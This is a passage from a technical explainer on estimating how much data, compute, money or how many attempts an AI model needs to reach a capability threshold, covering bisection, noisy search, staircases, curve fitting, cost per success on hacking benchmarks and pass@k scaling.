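The logarithmic midpoint matters most when the bracket is wide. Between 100 and 10,000 examples, the ordinary midpoint is 5,050, and if the run there passes, the remaining bracket still spans a factor of 50. The logarithmic midpoint is 1,000, which leaves a factor of 10 whether the run passes or fails. Starting low also usually uses fewer examples. Doubling from 100 to 800 uses 1,500 examples per seed, while halving from 12,800 to 400 uses 25,200.

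An experimenter can search separately for each seed and then summarise the resulting thresholds, instead of pooling the runs at each budget. Basareh and colleagues used this per-seed approach in their memorisation experiments.

### One wrong turn

Bisection works perfectly only if every verdict is right. Suppose the true success rate of a single run rises smoothly with the number of examples and reaches 50% at 650.

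| Examples | True success rate of one run | Chance of at least two successes in three |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3% | under 1% |
| 400 | 19% | 9% |
| 566 | 40% | 35% |
| 673 | 53% | 54% |
| 800 | 65% | 72% |

If each run succeeds with probability p, a budget passes with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. At p = 40%, exactly two runs succeed 28.8% of the time and all three succeed 6.4% of the time, so the budget passes 35.2% of the time.

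If the 566-example budget passes by luck, the bracket becomes 400 to 566, which excludes 650. All later tests fall inside this bracket, so they cannot correct the mistake. The search may well finish with a bracket of 476 to 566, which is as narrow as the correct one and gives no sign of the error.

With the success rates in this table, the search described above ends in the correct bracket only 23% of the time. It ends in one of the two neighbouring brackets another 38% of the time, which may be good enough for a rough estimate. In about a quarter of searches, the 800-example budget fails by chance, and the experimenter then tests only larger budgets.

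The formula also shows that, when two successes in three are required, a budget is more likely to pass than fail whenever p is above 50%, so the search tends toward a budget with 50% reliability, not 67%. Requiring three successes in three raises that target to 79%, because 0.79³ is about one-half. To target 90% reliability, an experimenter would need to require six or seven successes in a row.

Adding runs makes a wrong verdict less likely, but many more are needed near the threshold. If the experimenter decides by majority, five runs cut the chance of a wrong pass to about 5% at 400 examples, where the true success rate is 19%. At 566 examples, where the true rate is 40%, reaching the same 5% takes about 65 runs. Extra runs are therefore most useful near the end of the search. It is sensible to retest both ends of the final bracket with new seeds, and to resume the search outside the bracket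 if either verdict changes.

### Searching with unreliable answers

Computer scientists call this problem noisy binary search. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2024) includes an example of a minimum-resource threshold, the number of samples an algorithm needs to succeed 90% of the time.

The model has n coins in a row, where each coin stands for a candidate budget and heads stands for a successful run. Each coin's probability of landing heads is unknown, but the probability never falls from one coin to the next. The searcher can flip any coin any number of times, and aims to find two neighbouring budgets between which the success rate comes within a tolerance ε (epsilon) of the required share q. Some tolerance is unavoidable because the success rates at 10,000 and 10,001 samples are almost identical.

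Karp and Kleinberg, who introduced this version of the problem, proved that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to log n / ε². Adding candidates is therefore cheap and adding precision is expensive. When q is 50%, the main term in the bound of Gretta and Price works out at about

0.35 × log₂ n / ε² runs.

For the 13 budgets on the grid and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, this gives about 130 runs. A thousand candidate budgets would need only about 350, but halving the tolerance to 5 points would quadruple the number of runs. These figures are for the hardest case, in which every budget's success rate is exactly ε away from q. In practice, most budgets are easier to classify, although Gretta and Price acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't fully exploit this.

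The algorithm replaces the bracket with a set of weights. For q = 50%, it works as follows:

1. Give every gap between neighbouring budgets the same weight, which represents the probability that the threshold lies there.
2. Run one test at the budget that divides the total weight in half.
3. After a success, multiply the weights below that budget by 1 + 2ε and those above it by 1 − 2ε. After a failure, do the reverse.
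4. Repeat from step 2 until most of the planned runs are used up.
5. Take a small, evenly spaced sample of the gaps visited, and spend the remaining runs finding an acceptable one among them.

With 13 budgets from 100 to 800 examples and a tolerance of 10 points, the first test is at 283. If it fails, the gaps above 283 have 60% of the weight, and the next test is one step up, at 336, whereas ordinary bisection would jump to 476. A lucky success at 566 reduces the weight on the correct gap by a fifth instead of eliminating it, and a later failure there restores most of the loss.

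The last step is necessary because the correct gap doesn't always end up with the most weight. When many budgets have success rates close to q, the tests can keep moving among them without settling on one. Gretta and Price prove that a certain share of the gaps visited will still be acceptable, so a sample of the visited gaps is very likely to include an acceptable one.

An algorithm with a better theoretical guarantee doesn't always need fewer runs in practice. Gretta and Price estimate that Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms would beat ordinary bisection with repeated tests only when the number of candidates exceeds 1 followed by about a hundred billion zeros. In simulations with a tolerance of 10 points, Gretta and Price's algorithm needed fewer runs than bisection with repeated tests above about 1,000 candidates, and 2.3 times fewer at a billion.

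Few threshold experiments have that many candidates. Token budgets from 1,000 to 10 million, spaced 5% apart, give about 190 candidates. With that few, an experimenter can reasonably use bisection with extra runs near the bracket. The full algorithm makes more sense when each run uses few resources and none of the candidates can be skipped, as when programmers search thousands of versions of a program for the one that introduced a fault, using a test that sometimes gives the wrong answer.

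Gretta and Price also used noisy search to measure how many samples each competing algorithm needs for an 85% success rate. They aimed one search at 80% and another at 90%, each with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, so that the two results would bracket the number needed for 85%. The same method can be used to bracket the threshold for other success rates.

### Staircases

A staircase is a simpler search that can recover from mistakes. The experimenter lowers the budget by one step after each success and raises it by one step after each failure. *4525 Estimates of Dose Response using the Dixon Up-and-Down Method* (Minard, 2020) reports that engineers first developed this up-and-down method for testing explosives. Anaesthetists now use it to find effective doses, and psychologists use it to find the faintest sound or light a person can detect.

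In the training example, a success at 673 leads to a test at 566. If that test succeeds by luck, the next is at 476, where a failure is likely and would send the experimenter back to 566. The tests therefore cluster around the 50% threshold, the budget where success and failure are equally likely, and the average budget across the tests estimates that threshold.

The plain staircase is poor at estimating thresholds for higher success rates, because it gathers few results near them. Fils, Kapessidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Monte Carlo simulation study comparing the up and down*, tested three dose-finding methods on simulated patients, with 25 possible doses and 5,000 simulations for each set of conditions. With 90 patients, the up-and-down method underestimated the doses that work for 90% and 95% of patients.

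A biased-coin staircase corrects for this by moving down less often. To find the 95% dose, the experimenter moves up after every failure. After a success, the experimenter repeats the same dose 95% of the time and moves down otherwise. In simulations with 100 patients, this method came close to the 95% dose when the search started below it. From some starting doses near or above the target, however, between 50% and 90% of the simulations produced no estimate.

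The third method, continual reassessment, did best overall. It starts with a guessed curve, updates it after every two patients, and gives the next pair the dose estimated to be nearest the target. It always produced an estimate and needed only 20 to 50 patients on average. But Fils and colleagues chose its restarting rules themselves. On the shallower curves, none of the three methods found the true 95% dose.

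Staircases work well when runs are cheap and quick and the required share of successes is about 50%. An evaluator could use one to find the token limit at which a finished model solves a task half the time. They work badly when a run takes days, because the experimenter has to wait for each result before choosing the next budget. If the required share is 90% or more, a biased coin will also keep the search among the largest budgets.

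### Fitting a curve to every result

Bisection uses a result to choose the next budget and then keeps only the verdict. A fitted curve uses all the individual runs at once. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape when plotted against the logarithm of the budget:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + (x₀/x)ᵏ).

Here x₀ is the budget with a 50% success rate and k determines how steeply the curve rises. The experimenter finds the values of x₀ and k that make the observed successes and failures most likely. The threshold for any required share q is then

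T = x₀ × (q / (1 − q))^(1/k).

The success rates in the table above come from a curve with x₀ = 650 and k = 3. Its threshold is 650 examples for a required share of 50%, 1,032 for 80% and 1,352 for 90%. If no run used more than 800 examples, the last two figures depend entirely on the curve having the right shape.

The main danger is that the success rate plateaus below the target. Some seeds never learn a skill however much data they get, as Zhao and colleagues found in their experiments on forming questions. If 15% of seeds never learn, no budget produces 90% success, but this logistic curve still gives a finite threshold because it always approaches 100%. Checking for a plateau requires at least a few runs well above the estimated threshold.

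Fitting also fails if every run below some budget fails and every run above it succeeds. The fit then keeps improving as k increases, so no finite slope is best. One remedy is to penalise extreme values. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates time horizons with a penalised logistic fit, although its horizontal axis is task length rather than budget.

Isotonic regression is a more cautious choice when the shape of the curve is in doubt, because it assumes only that success rates don't fall as the budget rises. If two runs out of five succeed at 400 examples and one out of five at 566, it pools them and assigns both budgets a rate of 30%. *Extensions of the mTPI and TEQR designs to include non-monotone efficacy* explains that small samples can produce such a dip even when the true rate is rising. Because isotonic regression assumes so little, it cannot estimate a threshold beyond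 the budgets tested.

A logistic fit works well when the runs cover both sides of the threshold and the required share is moderate. It can use results from a grid, a bisection or a staircase. Very low or high shares are harder to target. Two established methods for pass/fail data target shares between about 10% and 90% and need fairly accurate prior knowledge of the curve, according to *A Sequential Design for Extreme Quantile Estimation Under Binary Sampling*. This limits a safety researcher who wants to know how much training data makes a dangerous behaviour appear in 1% of models.

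### Cutting one long run short

An experimenter can often read a threshold in tokens, dollars or attempts from the record of one long run, without a search. Thresholds in training examples or model size need a search. A threshold in training steps may also need one, because developers usually lower the learning rate on a schedule that depends on the planned length of training. A model saved at step 1,000 of a 10,000-step run therefore differs from one trained in a complete 1,000-step run.

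*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) applied this method to agents that attempt computer security tasks. Each agent tried each of 39 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark three times, usually with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt. The researchers then replayed the finished records with a limit of $0.80, counting an attempt as failed if its spending passed that amount. Each of these results places the threshold for 80% success above a limit, below one, or between two.

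| Model | Success with a $0.80 limit | Success in the full run | Threshold for 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | at most $0.80 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | between $0.80 and $2.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | above the full run's limit |

Replaying the same records at limits between $0.80 and $2.10 would narrow DeepSeek's bracket without new runs. But a replay cannot show what would happen at a limit higher than the original run's. DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 43.9% both with and without the $0.80 limit because its original limit was only $0.75, so the replay removed nothing. Kassianik and colleagues warn against concluding that more money would not have helped it.

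Replaying also removes one source of chance, because both scores come from the same attempts. In separate runs on a set of defensive investigations, DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 73.0% with a $2.10 limit and 73.9% with a $4.20 limit. The 95% interval for the difference was −4.9 to +6.9 points. Total spending fell from $43.50 to $39.29, even though the limit had doubled.

A curve with a point at every budget can look more certain than it is when it is based on only five attempts. AISI says its samples were large enough to show that success rises with the token budget, but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

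The more serious problem is that an agent may work differently when it knows its budget is small, which affects the early part of the *ScienceIDE* curves. In a note on measuring agents' ability, METR (2026) points out that a long run cut off early is comparable to a short run only if the agent's actions depend on what has already happened and not on what it expects. METR recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

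The agents in *Beyond Success Rate* did not know their spending limits, so the limits could not have changed their plans. The replayed thresholds are therefore reasonable estimates for agents that don't know their limits, but many users will tell agents what their limits are. Anthropic's developer guide *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows Claude a running count of its remaining tokens, which Claude uses to set priorities and finish in an orderly way.

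Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises the same objection to METR's curves of cost against time horizon in a comment on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). The curves come from cutting agents off early, so he thinks they probably greatly understate the best performance available at low cost. An agent that leaves an essential part of a task until its budget is nearly gone, as he says GPT-5 does, will perform much worse at small budgets than it could.

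If he is right, replaying overstates the threshold, and an attacker may need fewer resources for a dangerous task than the replay suggests. An evaluator can check this with few resources by running the agent afresh at one or two small budgets, with the limit stated in the instructions.

Replaying also requires a way to judge unfinished work. This is easy in a hacking challenge, because the agent either has the secret string or doesn't. METR notes that intermediate results are harder to measure when checking them is expensive.

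### More must not hurt

All of these searches assume monotonicity: more of the resource never lowers the chance of success. Bisection depends on this assumption most, because one failure rules out every smaller budget. Suppose a skill appears at 800 examples and disappears by 3,000. An experimenter who starts at 100 will find the right threshold, but one who starts at 3,200 will see a failure, keep doubling, and report a censored threshold.

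It is not unusual for more of a resource to make success less likely. Zhao and colleagues found that widening a network could first lower the chance of success and then raise it. Adding harmless examples to a fixed set of harmful ones can also weaken an unwanted behaviour, even though the total amount of data grows. If success might not rise steadily with the resource, a coarse grid across the whole range is a better start than doubling. Bisection can then locate the crossing of interest more precisely.

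Replayed curves can hide a violation because they count a success even if the model later undoes it. In runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues found that success rates dropped on most benchmarks when they scored the first or last answer instead of the best one. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, the models kept their correct answers and the scores did not change. The threshold for producing a correct answer at any point can therefore be lower than the threshold for submitting one.

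The experimenter also has to decide whether to adjust the other settings as the budget changes. A learning rate that works for 100 examples may be wrong for 800. Tuning it at each budget takes many more runs, but gives the threshold for a competent user rather than for one particular recipe. The two thresholds can be far apart. Basareh and colleagues needed much wider networks when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size. Training length needs the same care, because with a fixed number of steps, a model trained on 800 examples sees each one an eighth as often as a model trained on 100.

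The probabilities above apply only if the runs are independent. Three runs with different seeds but the same 566 examples may all fail because that set happens to be poor. Drawing a new set for each run avoids this and makes the result an estimate for 566 examples in general rather than for one particular set.

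## What does one success cost when attempts can be repeated?

A threshold in attempts follows directly from the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For this chance to reach a required level s, the smallest number of attempts is

k = log(1 − s) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

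The security company Irregular, which tests new AI models for their developers, reports in *When Success Rates Mislead* that a leading model solved a hacking challenge involving a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs. The average cost was $3.81 per run.

| Chance of at least one success | Runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | $156 |
| 90% | 135 | $514 |
| 95% | 175 | $667 |
| 99% | 269 | $1,025 |

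Irregular reports a different figure, the expected cost per success (total cost divided by successes). Let m be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The person makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, fails and has to start again, so m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. If an attempt costs c on average, the expected cost per success is c/p, which here is $3.81 / 0.017, or $224.

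Someone with exactly $224, the expected cost of one success, can afford 58 runs and has a 63% chance of success. A 95% chance takes 175 runs, or $667, which is about three times the expected cost. The ratio is close to three whenever p is small. A person with $667 who stops at the first success will spend about $213 on average and seldom the full amount, but must be prepared to lose all of it. The 175 runs are a threshold because they are tied to a success criterion of 95%, whereas the $224 is an average.

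A weaker model can be cheaper overall. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) compares a system that succeeds in 10% of attempts with one that succeeds in 2%. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the stronger system needs 29 attempts and the weaker one needs 149. If the weaker system costs a tenth as much per attempt, its total cost is about half the stronger system's. If it costs 1.6 times as much per attempt because each one takes longer, its total cost is more than eight times as high.

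### What the price includes

Nearly all of the $224 is spent on failed runs. Irregular's successful runs cost $2.87 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while many failed runs continue until they hit the limit. The difference is much larger in Irregular's other example, in which the model had to move through a network and exploit a recently disclosed flaw. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, but the average across all runs was $40.18 and only 4.16% succeeded, so the expected cost per success was $965.

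That figure depends heavily on when the evaluator stops a failing run. Suppose every successful run had finished within $10. Stopping all runs at $10 would have kept every success and cut the expected cost to about $238. A cap that is too low also raises the cost, because it cuts off runs that were about to succeed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found both effects on difficult challenges: as the cap rose, the cost per success fell and then climbed again. AISI therefore suggests calculating it at several caps and looking for the lowest point. (How far a single long run can get is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

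Economists' work on production costs led to the same formula. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's cost-of-pass as its expected cost per attempt at a problem divided by its probability of answering correctly. The cost-of-pass is infinite if the model can never answer correctly. The paper also defines a frontier cost-of-pass, the lowest cost among all available models and a human expert, which stays finite because the expert can always do the job. The expert's cost is a useful baseline for misuse, because a model makes an attack cheaper only if it costs less than hiring someone who already knows how to carry it out.

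The cheapest model depends on the task. Erol and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. For two-digit addition, a correct answer cost about 400 times as much with OpenAI's o1 as with the small Llama-3.1-8B. On problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, o1 was the cheaper of the two. When each problem went to either o1 or a human expert, whichever was cheaper, a correct answer cost $2.85 on average, compared with $15.33 when the choice was between Llama-3.1-8B and the expert.

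Average cost per success across several tasks can mislead when some tasks remain unsolved. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives Irregular's averages for three categories of hacking challenge as $10.8, $3.7 and $12.9, counting only solved challenges. Unsolved challenges have censored costs, and leaving them out can make a more capable model look worse. If a model solves nine challenges at $5 each and fails the tenth, its average is $5. If its successor solves the same nine at $5 each and the tenth for $500, the average rises to $54.50.

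### When nothing succeeds

When successes are rare, the cost per success is hard to estimate precisely. If the 1.7% success rate came from 2 successes in 118 runs, for example, its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.2% to 6%, and the expected cost per success could be from about $64 to more than $1,800.

When every run fails, the evidence supports only a lower bound on the cost of a success, although the formula gives an infinite cost. At 95% confidence, n failures in n runs rule out success rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 failures, this limit is just under 3%. At $3.81 a run, the evaluator has spent $381 and can conclude only that a success costs at least $129 on average.

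When there are many runs, the lower bound on the cost of a success is about a third of the money spent. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that the evaluator abandoned after $2. If each sum paid for a hundred runs, a success costs at least about $3,400 on the first task and at least 68 cents on the second. A table could list both as "unsolved", so a report of failure has to state what the evaluator spent, including on tools and human help.

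A model that fails an evaluation may still succeed if it is given more attempts. In the simulated network attacks in OpenAI's system card, a model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. GPT-5.2 failed three of the nine scenarios, but 16 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 17%, at which an attacker would need about six attempts on average. The card also warns that its method for calculating confidence intervals, the bootstrap, can make them too narrow when the success rate is near zero. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the recorded attempts, so if every recorded attempt failed, every new sample contains only failures and the interval shrinks to exactly 0%.

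Irregular treats zero successes as a sign that a task is probably beyond the model's ability. That is reasonable after heavy spending, but *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows that no number of failures can prove a task impossible. If the true success rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred runs will all fail 99% of the time, so the results will usually look the same as those for an impossible task. At Irregular's price per run, a success would cost $38,100 on average, which is expensive for a lone criminal but trivial for a government. To measure the actual price, an evaluator can keep sampling until an attempt passes, as in the PassUntil method, but has to pay for every failed attempt.

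### Easy tasks hide hard ones

The formulas above apply to repeated attempts at one task. Success rates differ between tasks, so a failure suggests that the task is harder than average and that the next attempt at it is less likely to succeed.

Suppose tasks have success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The share still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all success rates p, which is 1/(k + 1). If every task instead had the average success rate of 50%, the unsolved share would halve with each attempt.

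| Share of tasks to be solved | Attempts per task if all succeed at 50% | Attempts per task when rates vary |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 9 |
| 95% | 5 | 19 |
| 99% | 7 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 999 |

Applying the average success rate to every task overstates how often repeated attempts succeed, and it understates the average cost of a success by even more. At $1 per attempt, a 50% average success rate suggests $2 per success. But if tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit. A real benchmark has finitely many tasks, so the mean is finite if every task can be solved, but a few very hard tasks can account for most of it.

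The curve 1/(k + 1) is close to a power law, in which the failure rate is proportional to k⁻ᵇ, with b = 1 here. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why such curves are common. It reanalyses repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and at jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with a harmful request) with 159 prompts. The failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, but the average over all of them mostly followed a power law.

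They proved that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b in the number of attempts when the density of tasks with a single-attempt success rate p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, and, under mild conditions, only then. The smaller b is, the more tasks have tiny success rates, and these dominate the average once the easier tasks are solved. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers broke its safeguards on every prompt within the allowed attempts, so it had no group of very resistant prompts, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

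The exponent b determines how quickly the number of attempts grows as the unsolved share shrinks. Halving that share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if b is 1. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) measured an exponent of 0.34 for a small Llama model on 164 programming problems, and they describe exponents below 1 as the common case for language models. At an exponent of 0.34, halving the unsolved share takes 7.7 times as many attempts, and cutting it to a tenth takes nearly 900 times as many.

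### Training changes the exponent

Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, asks how training affects this exponent, using a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. A linear predictor learns from N examples with noisy answers. Each question has its own level of noise, and the noisiest questions are the hard ones. An attempt succeeds if a fresh noisy answer lands within a fixed distance of the prediction. For large k, the failure rate is approximately

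A × k^(−β) + B × k^(−γ),

where A and B don't depend on k. The exponent β (beta) reflects how many questions are extremely noisy, and training cannot change it. The exponent γ (gamma) reflects the predictor's own errors, which make even moderately noisy questions behave like hard ones. As N grows, those errors shrink and γ rises. The term with the smaller exponent falls more slowly and eventually dominates, so the observed exponent rises with training until it levels off at β.

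Further training can raise the success rate of the first attempt and also make each extra attempt more productive. If training raised the exponent from 0.34 to 0.68, halving the unsolved share would take 2.8 times as many attempts instead of 7.7 times as many. Levi concludes that a developer with a fixed budget should favour training while the exponent is still rising and further attempts once it has levelled off.

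Levi found the predicted rise and plateau in simulations, in an image-labelling task, and in a small language model fine-tuned on between 10 and 6,309 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. These experiments give modest support for applying the result to frontier models. The theory describes a linear predictor with a perfect check on its answers and assumes that task difficulty is fixed. Levi acknowledges that a stronger language model may in effect simplify a task, which would move the plateau.

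### Any target or one particular target

Hard tasks matter less to someone who will accept any success, because that person can abandon a task after a failure and try another. In the example with evenly spread success rates and $1 attempts, trying every task once costs $2 per success. Going back to the unsolved tasks costs $3 per success in the second round, $11 in the tenth and $101 in the hundredth, because the remaining tasks are increasingly hard.

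Meir and colleagues proved that when nobody knows the tasks' difficulties in advance, the best way to allocate independent attempts is to cycle through the unsolved tasks, trying each one once per round. On recorded attempts at real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, cycling solved the same share of problems at 18 to 38 times lower cost than working on each problem until it was solved.

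Total cost divided by total successes is a fair guide to the cost per success for an attacker with thousands of possible victims, though it may be too high if the attacker skips the hard cases. An attacker who wants one particular system needs the cost for that system. If attempts cost $1 each and a model succeeds in half its attempts on one target and 1% on another, a success costs an average of $2 on the first and $100 on the second. Pooling equal numbers of attempts on both gives about $3.92.

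It is difficult to estimate from a few attempts how many a hard task will need for one success. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that a straight line fitted to the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes can mislead, because the early trend may come from a term that later fades. They instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves, to the tasks' success rates and direct more attempts to the hardest tasks. This predicted results at large numbers of attempts better than earlier methods did.

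But the forecast still depends on the assumed curve. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that pooled results from n attempts per task generally do not determine the failure rate beyond n attempts, however many tasks are added. They tested this on four public sets of results with 10,000 attempts per task. Given only what 16 attempts per task would reveal, the highest possible failure rate at 1,000 attempts ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the set. With 64 attempts per task, the gap shrank to about 3% on the two sets of competition mathematics problems, but only assuming unlimited tasks.

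One of the four sets shows why a smooth curve can fail. Of 127 school mathematics problems, a Llama model solved 126 in more than 20% of attempts and the last in 13 of 10,000. With one way of smoothing the counts, the beta forecast understated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85. At the other extreme, 87 of 140 programming contest problems had no success in 10,000 attempts each. These results put the success rate for each of those 87 problems below about 0.03% but don't show whether it is zero.

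### Prices change, and some targets allow one try

Token prices fall over time, so a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Irregular therefore suggests reporting token counts alongside costs or repeating the tests regularly. Another option is to hold token prices fixed, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* does. It finds that successful runs were substantially cheaper than with the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Success on the easy challenges also rose from 14% to 63%. That increase alone would cut the pooled cost per success by a factor of 4.5 if the average run cost the same. By contrast, Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Sol's average cost per success was about the same as that of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, or slightly higher.

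The cost of a success also depends on who makes the attempts. A skilled group with good tools already built may spend less per attempt than the evaluator did, and a novice who cannot reproduce the evaluator's set-up will spend more. Irregular recommends leaving a margin for attackers with better methods. Test systems often lack active defenders, which biases the measured cost downwards.

Cost matters much less when a failed attempt alerts the defenders. With a single try, the attacker in the first example has a 1.7% chance of success, and three tries raise it only to 5%. If the defenders halve the chance of success after each failure, the chance of ever succeeding stays below 3.4%, even with unlimited money. Irregular therefore recommends its measure for attackers who can try many targets with little fear of consequences, and the success rate over a few attempts when detection has serious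 consequences.

Repeated attempts also help little if someone cannot tell which one worked. Checking for a secret string, as in Irregular's tests, costs almost nothing. If checking each result took $5 worth of a person's time, the expected cost per success in the first example would rise from $224 to $518.

An automatic checker is cheaper, but its errors accumulate over many attempts. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives an example in which 1% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct results and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 90 correct results and 99 wrong ones, so fewer than half of the accepted results are right. Without a checker, a user can take the most common of several answers, but this discards a correct answer that appears only once in sixty attempts. Erol and colleagues found that such majority voting was rarely worth its cost.

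## How much compute do agents need to finish hard tasks?

Repeating short attempts does not help when a task needs more tokens than any one attempt allows. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A hundred attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore probably all fail, despite using a billion tokens in total.

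### What larger budgets bought

McFadyen and colleagues measured how far single long runs can get on seven benchmarks. They ran six models on five of them: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. For the other two, they reused results from ten models on AISI's 71 hacking challenges, capped at 50 million tokens per run, and from five models on The Last Ones, capped at 100 million.

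On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted every task ten times. In five runs, it received feedback on each answer, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other five, it learned only that the system had saved its answer. Any of these runs also ended early if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. The cyber agents made five runs per task and always learned when they had succeeded. Once a run's working text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with its own summary.

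The table compares results at the caps with results at the largest budgets that published evaluations normally use. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, so the gains can be compared.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
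| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Performance on TerminalBench seems to have improved little, but the cap was only 1.4 times the usual budget, and the curve was rising nearly as steeply as FrontierMath's on a logarithmic scale. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

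More compute did little to improve results on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. HealthBench scores rose 0.3 points with a token cap more than 600 times the usual budget. Few of these runs used up their tokens. Without feedback, every HealthBench run and 92% of SWE-Bench Pro runs ended because the model was repeating itself, whereas about a third of TerminalBench runs hit the cap. A flat curve shows that the model stopped making progress under this procedure, but better tools or prompts might still get it further.

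Extra tokens also did little for weak models on hard tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped advancing on The Last Ones before it reached the cap, and on FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off early. Claude Mythos Preview levelled off on The Last Ones too, but close to the end of the attack.

Extra compute helped more when models got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On TerminalBench, models with feedback got 90% of the benefit of resubmitting within five submissions, while models without it needed up to 14. A threshold measured with feedback therefore applies to users who can check answers as they go.

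On AISI's hacking challenges, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, as AISI found in its earlier study with Irregular. The threshold therefore grows exponentially with the target success rate. If a doubling adds d points, raising the target by 10 points multiplies the threshold by 2^(10/d). In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 5.4 points per doubling, so every further 10 points would take 3.6 times as many tokens.

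### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared using a token budget for one long run with splitting it across ten short runs, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the full cap, splitting the budget raised success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On the other three benchmarks, it raised success by about 3 to 6 percentage points, and ten short runs beat one long run only when the total budget was near the cap.

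Part of the HealthBench gain may come from grading error. The model that graded the answers made large random errors, and when a rule needs only one success in ten, upward errors can create false successes that downward errors don't offset. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go up as often as down, but that applies to an average, not to this rule.

Newer models gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

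Evaluations since July 2026 suggest that agents do better on large tasks with one long run than with several shorter ones. *Infrathon* (2026) tested agents on optimising the software infrastructure behind AI models. One long run beat two or four shorter runs with the same total GPU time in nine of 12 comparisons, including all four that involved a whole system. On the smallest tasks, the best of four short runs matched the long run or did slightly better. OpenAI's Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three.

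*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studies open-ended tasks, where a solution can always improve. Agents made fast progress early in a run, then slowed until extra tokens helped less than they would have in independent new runs. The most token-efficient method is therefore to continue a run while it is still productive and then start a new one. A threshold measured with one uninterrupted run may overstate the compute needed by a user who restarts at the right moment.

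### Tokens and human working time

In a companion analysis, AISI looked up the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each task. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR, with 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and 78 hacking challenges, with 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The minimum followed a power law in h, the time the task takes a skilled person:

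minimum tokens ≈ a × hᵇ, with b between roughly 0.7 and 1.0.

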